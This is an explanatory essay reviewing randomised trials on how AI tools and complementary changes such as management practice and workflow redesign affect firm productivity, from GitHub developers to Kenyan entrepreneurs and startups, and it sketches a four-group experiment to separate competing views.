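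Gains within the existing process may also shrink before they reach a customer. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a code-sharing platform. Developers who had adopted every kind of coding tool, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, made 180% more commits (saved changes to code) and worked on 50% more projects, but published only 30% more releases (packaged versions that people can install).

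The explanation Demirer and colleagues give is that people still have to review the code and decide what to release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, where zero would mean that neither can replace the other at all. If code and review start at 1 and matter equally, which is an assumption made here for illustration, an elasticity of 0.25 implies:

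*output = (0.5 × code^−3 + 0.5 × review^−3)^(−1/3)*

Doubling the code then raises output by 21%. Even unlimited code would raise it by only 26% unless people also reviewed more.

This study was not a randomised trial, and developers may adopt a new tool just as they start an ambitious project. Autocomplete was associated with 36% more commits in this study, compared with 14% in the lotteries that Cui and colleagues analysed, although the lottery estimate has a margin of error of about 20 points either way. But starting an ambitious project should also raise releases, so it does not easily explain why releases rose so much less than commits. A better alternative explanation is that each release now contains more. However, the total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase in any of four large marketplaces, which counts against this explanation.

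A firm can avoid this problem by measuring sales directly. Fang, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI and Sales Productivity*, ran a series of randomised experiments on a large online retail platform, covering millions of users and products. Adding AI raised sales by as much as 16.3% in one workflow and had no detectable effect in another. The effect depended on how much AI improved on what the platform already did. AI may therefore add least where a firm already does a job well. Under the third view, the opposite should hold if good existing practice complements AI. But every workflow belonged to the same company, so the results can't show how a less digital retailer would have done.

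### When firms get AI

The Kenyan trial by Otis and colleagues randomised whole businesses, though very small ones. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Real AI Divide Isn’t Who Uses It Most*, half of the 640 entrepreneurs got an assistant built on GPT-4 that they could question over WhatsApp. The others got standard business guides from the International Labour Organization, so the trial compared AI advice with written advice.

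The AI assistant had no clear average effect, but its effect varied with prior performance. The published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports that the assistant caused weak performers to do nearly 10% worse. The gain of over 15% among strong performers is less certain.

Weaker and stronger performers asked similar questions and received similar advice, but acted on different parts of it. Weaker performers were more likely to cut prices, offer discounts or buy advertising. A shop that buys an item for 90 shillings and sells it for 100 must sell twice as many after a 5% price cut to earn the same profit. Stronger performers chose changes that suited their business. One found a source of backup power for blackouts, and another began renting out gaming accessories in a cybercafe.

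In the coding trials, by contrast, less experienced developers gained more than experienced ones. One possible reason is that judgement matters more when mistakes take longer to show. A developer can find out within minutes whether suggested code runs, while a shopkeeper may wait weeks to learn whether a discount has paid off.

The Kenyan lottery makes the estimated effect within each group credible, but it does not explain why the effects differ between groups, because past performance was not randomly assigned. Strong performers may have had better judgement, but they may also have had more cash to try an idea, or shops in better places. To establish that judgement complements AI, researchers would have to randomise something that improves judgement, such as training in how to assess advice.

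### When firms get the complement

Two experiments from before generative AI randomised changes in how firms work. The better known tested management consulting at 17 textile firms around Mumbai, according to *Increasing Firm Productivity through Management Consulting Services in India* from J-PAL, a research network that runs randomised trials. Consultants diagnosed problems at both treatment and control plants, but helped only the treatment plants fix them.

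The Innovation Growth Lab reports that quality defects at the treatment plants fell by about a third and inventories by about a sixth, while output rose by 9.4%. Annual profits rose by about $325,000 per plant. Bloom and colleagues also found that the treated firms had opened more plants within three years.

These results support part of the first view, since they show that better management raises productivity even without AI. The 17% rise is much larger than most estimates of AI's effect, but these plants started out badly managed, and better-run firms would have less to gain.

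The trial also gives a reason to doubt the correlation test for complements, because the test works only if firms choose well. The consulting would have cost about $250,000 at market prices, less than one year's extra profit, yet the owners had not bought it. The main reason seems to have been a lack of information, though J-PAL describes the evidence on the owners' reasons as speculative. Owners doubted that simple routines such as recording defects would be profitable, and often had never heard of others, such as daily factory meetings.

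*Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption* (Atkin, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2017) reports the second experiment, with football makers in Sialkot, Pakistan. The researchers invented a way to cut the main raw material with less waste and gave the technology to randomly chosen firms. Nearly all of these firms stood to gain, but 15 months later few were using it, even though they knew about it.

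Atkin and colleagues suspected the way firms paid their workers was to blame. Most cutters earned a fixed amount per piece. Suppose a cutter earns 10 rupees a sheet and cuts 50 sheets a day. If the new method slows him to 45 sheets, he loses 50 rupees a day while the owner keeps everything saved on material, so he has good reason to tell the owner the method does not work.

The researchers therefore ran a second lottery among the firms that already had the technology. In the winning firms, they offered one cutter and one printer about a month's earnings if they could show the owner that they knew how to use the technology. This small payment significantly increased adoption.

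J-PAL's *Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption* adds that neither managers' ability nor firm size was systematically related to adoption. This counts against the first view, at least for this technology in this town. The trial also shows that a firm can own a useful technology and get nothing from it until it changes something else, as the third view holds. But the second lottery measured adoption rather than profits, and a one-off bonus is a much smaller change than a new pay system.

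### Teaching startups where AI fits

*Mapping AI into Production*, by Kim, Kim and Koning (2026), reports a randomised experiment in a ten-week online programme for 515 young, fast-growing startups. Every startup got advanced AI models, credits to pay for using them, and technical training, according to *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?* from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard. A lottery decided only what the founders studied in a separate series of workshops. The treatment group studied companies that had reorganised their work around AI, while the control group studied general business methods.

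One case was an accounts receivable company. In the conventional process, clerks followed eight steps to copy figures between spreadsheets, accounting software and bank websites. Nielsen explains in *Redesigning Workflows for AI* that the company used AI to run the whole sequence rather than to speed up one step, and left people to deal with the exceptions.

| Outcome | Treatment group compared with control group |
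|---|---|
| Uses found for AI | 44% more |
| Business tasks completed | 12% more |
| Chance of gaining paying customers | 18% higher |
| Revenue | 1.9 times as high |
| Outside investment sought | 39.5% lower |
| Demand for labour | No change |

The revenue result is the most striking but not the most reliable, because the gains were largest among the top tenth of firms. Buteau, in *AI Adoption Fails When Firms Cannot Map It to Work*, reports that the treatment group had 255 firms. If the average control firm earned $1,000 during the programme and the average treated firm earned $1,900, the treated firms together would have earned $229,500 more than they would have at the control average. Six startups earning $40,000 each could account for that whole difference, and one treated startup did go from no revenue to $40,000 in the ten weeks.

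The result for customers does not depend on a few very successful ventures. It corresponds to a difference of 11 percentage points, from about 61% to 72%, which by a simple calculation is more than two and a half times its standard error. *AI and Early Stage Venture Formation* (2025), the researchers' registered plan, specified in advance that having customers was part of a primary outcome and the amount of revenue was a secondary one.

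The trial is strong evidence that firms with the same AI can get very different results from it. It does not show whether the treated firms did better because they reorganised or because they used more AI, since the workshops encouraged both. Some of the 44% may also be due to founders having learned to notice and report uses of AI.

Startups are also unusually easy to reorganise. The median startup had a team of four and probably few old routines to give up. At a large insurer, the same workshops might produce good ideas that nobody had the authority to carry out.

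### The experiment that would separate the three views

None of these trials randomised AI and a complement separately. A trial that did so with AI and process redesign would have the four groups that the performance test needs: AI only, redesign only, both and neither. Because assignment would be random, the effect of good management could not be mistaken for a joint gain from AI and redesign.

| Comparison | What it measures | Why it matters |
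|---|---|---|
| AI only − neither | AI's effect without redesign | The third view predicts little gain, or a loss |
| (Both − redesign only) − (AI only − neither) | The joint gain | The third view predicts a large one |
| Both − neither, each year | The path of measured productivity | The second view predicts a fall and then a rise |

The second view also predicts a smaller fall, or none, in the group that gets only AI. To test this, researchers would have to record the staff time that firms spent on redesign and follow whole firms for perhaps five to seven years, the period over which the gains from computers grew.

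The first view concerns firms that choose for themselves whether to use AI, so the researchers would need a fifth group in which they don't intervene. They could compare AI users with non-users in that group, then compare the result with the effect found through the lottery. The difference would show how inaccurate ordinary comparisons are, although part of the difference would arise because firms with more to gain from AI adopt it more often.

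Such an experiment would have to be very large. For a four-in-five chance of detecting a true joint gain, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, it needs approximately:

*total number of firms = 16 × 7.85 × (spread ÷ joint gain)²*

If the standard deviation of productivity among the firms is 30 log points, after allowing for how productive each was beforehand, and the joint gain is 5 log points, detecting the joint gain takes about 4,500 firms across the four groups. Detecting an average effect of AI of the same size would take only about 1,100. The joint gain requires four times as many because it is a difference between two differences, each estimated from only half the firms.

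About 2,250 of the 4,500 firms would need help with redesign. This would cost nearly $170 million at the reduced price of the Indian consulting, $75,000 per plant, and more than $560 million at the market price.

Not every firm would follow its assignment. Between 30% and 40% of the developers in the coding trials never tried the tool. If only 60% of firms carried out the redesign, the measurable joint gain would fall from 5 points to 3, and the experiment would need about 12,600 firms to detect it.

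Keeping AI away from the other groups would be even harder. Microsoft could not do it for a full year, even with its own employees. AI use also keeps changing after a firm adopts it, so an experiment lasting several years would end up testing a different technology from the one it started with. Chatterji and colleagues found that companies that had bought ChatGPT Enterprise by June 2025 were generating nearly four times as much text with it by March 2026.

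If the joint gain from AI and redesign were 20 points instead of 5, fewer than 300 firms would be enough, and the experiment would cost much less. To reduce the cost, researchers could start with firms where they expect the two to depend heavily on each other, and use workshops instead of consultants.

Of the trials from 2025 and 2026, the one by Kim and colleagues comes closest, with two of the four groups: AI with general business advice, and AI with advice on reorganising around it. The registered plan also includes checking which startups are still operating six months after the programme, but six months is too short to test the J-curve. A second lottery for the AI credits and training could create the other two groups, but many founders who lost it would probably pay for AI themselves.
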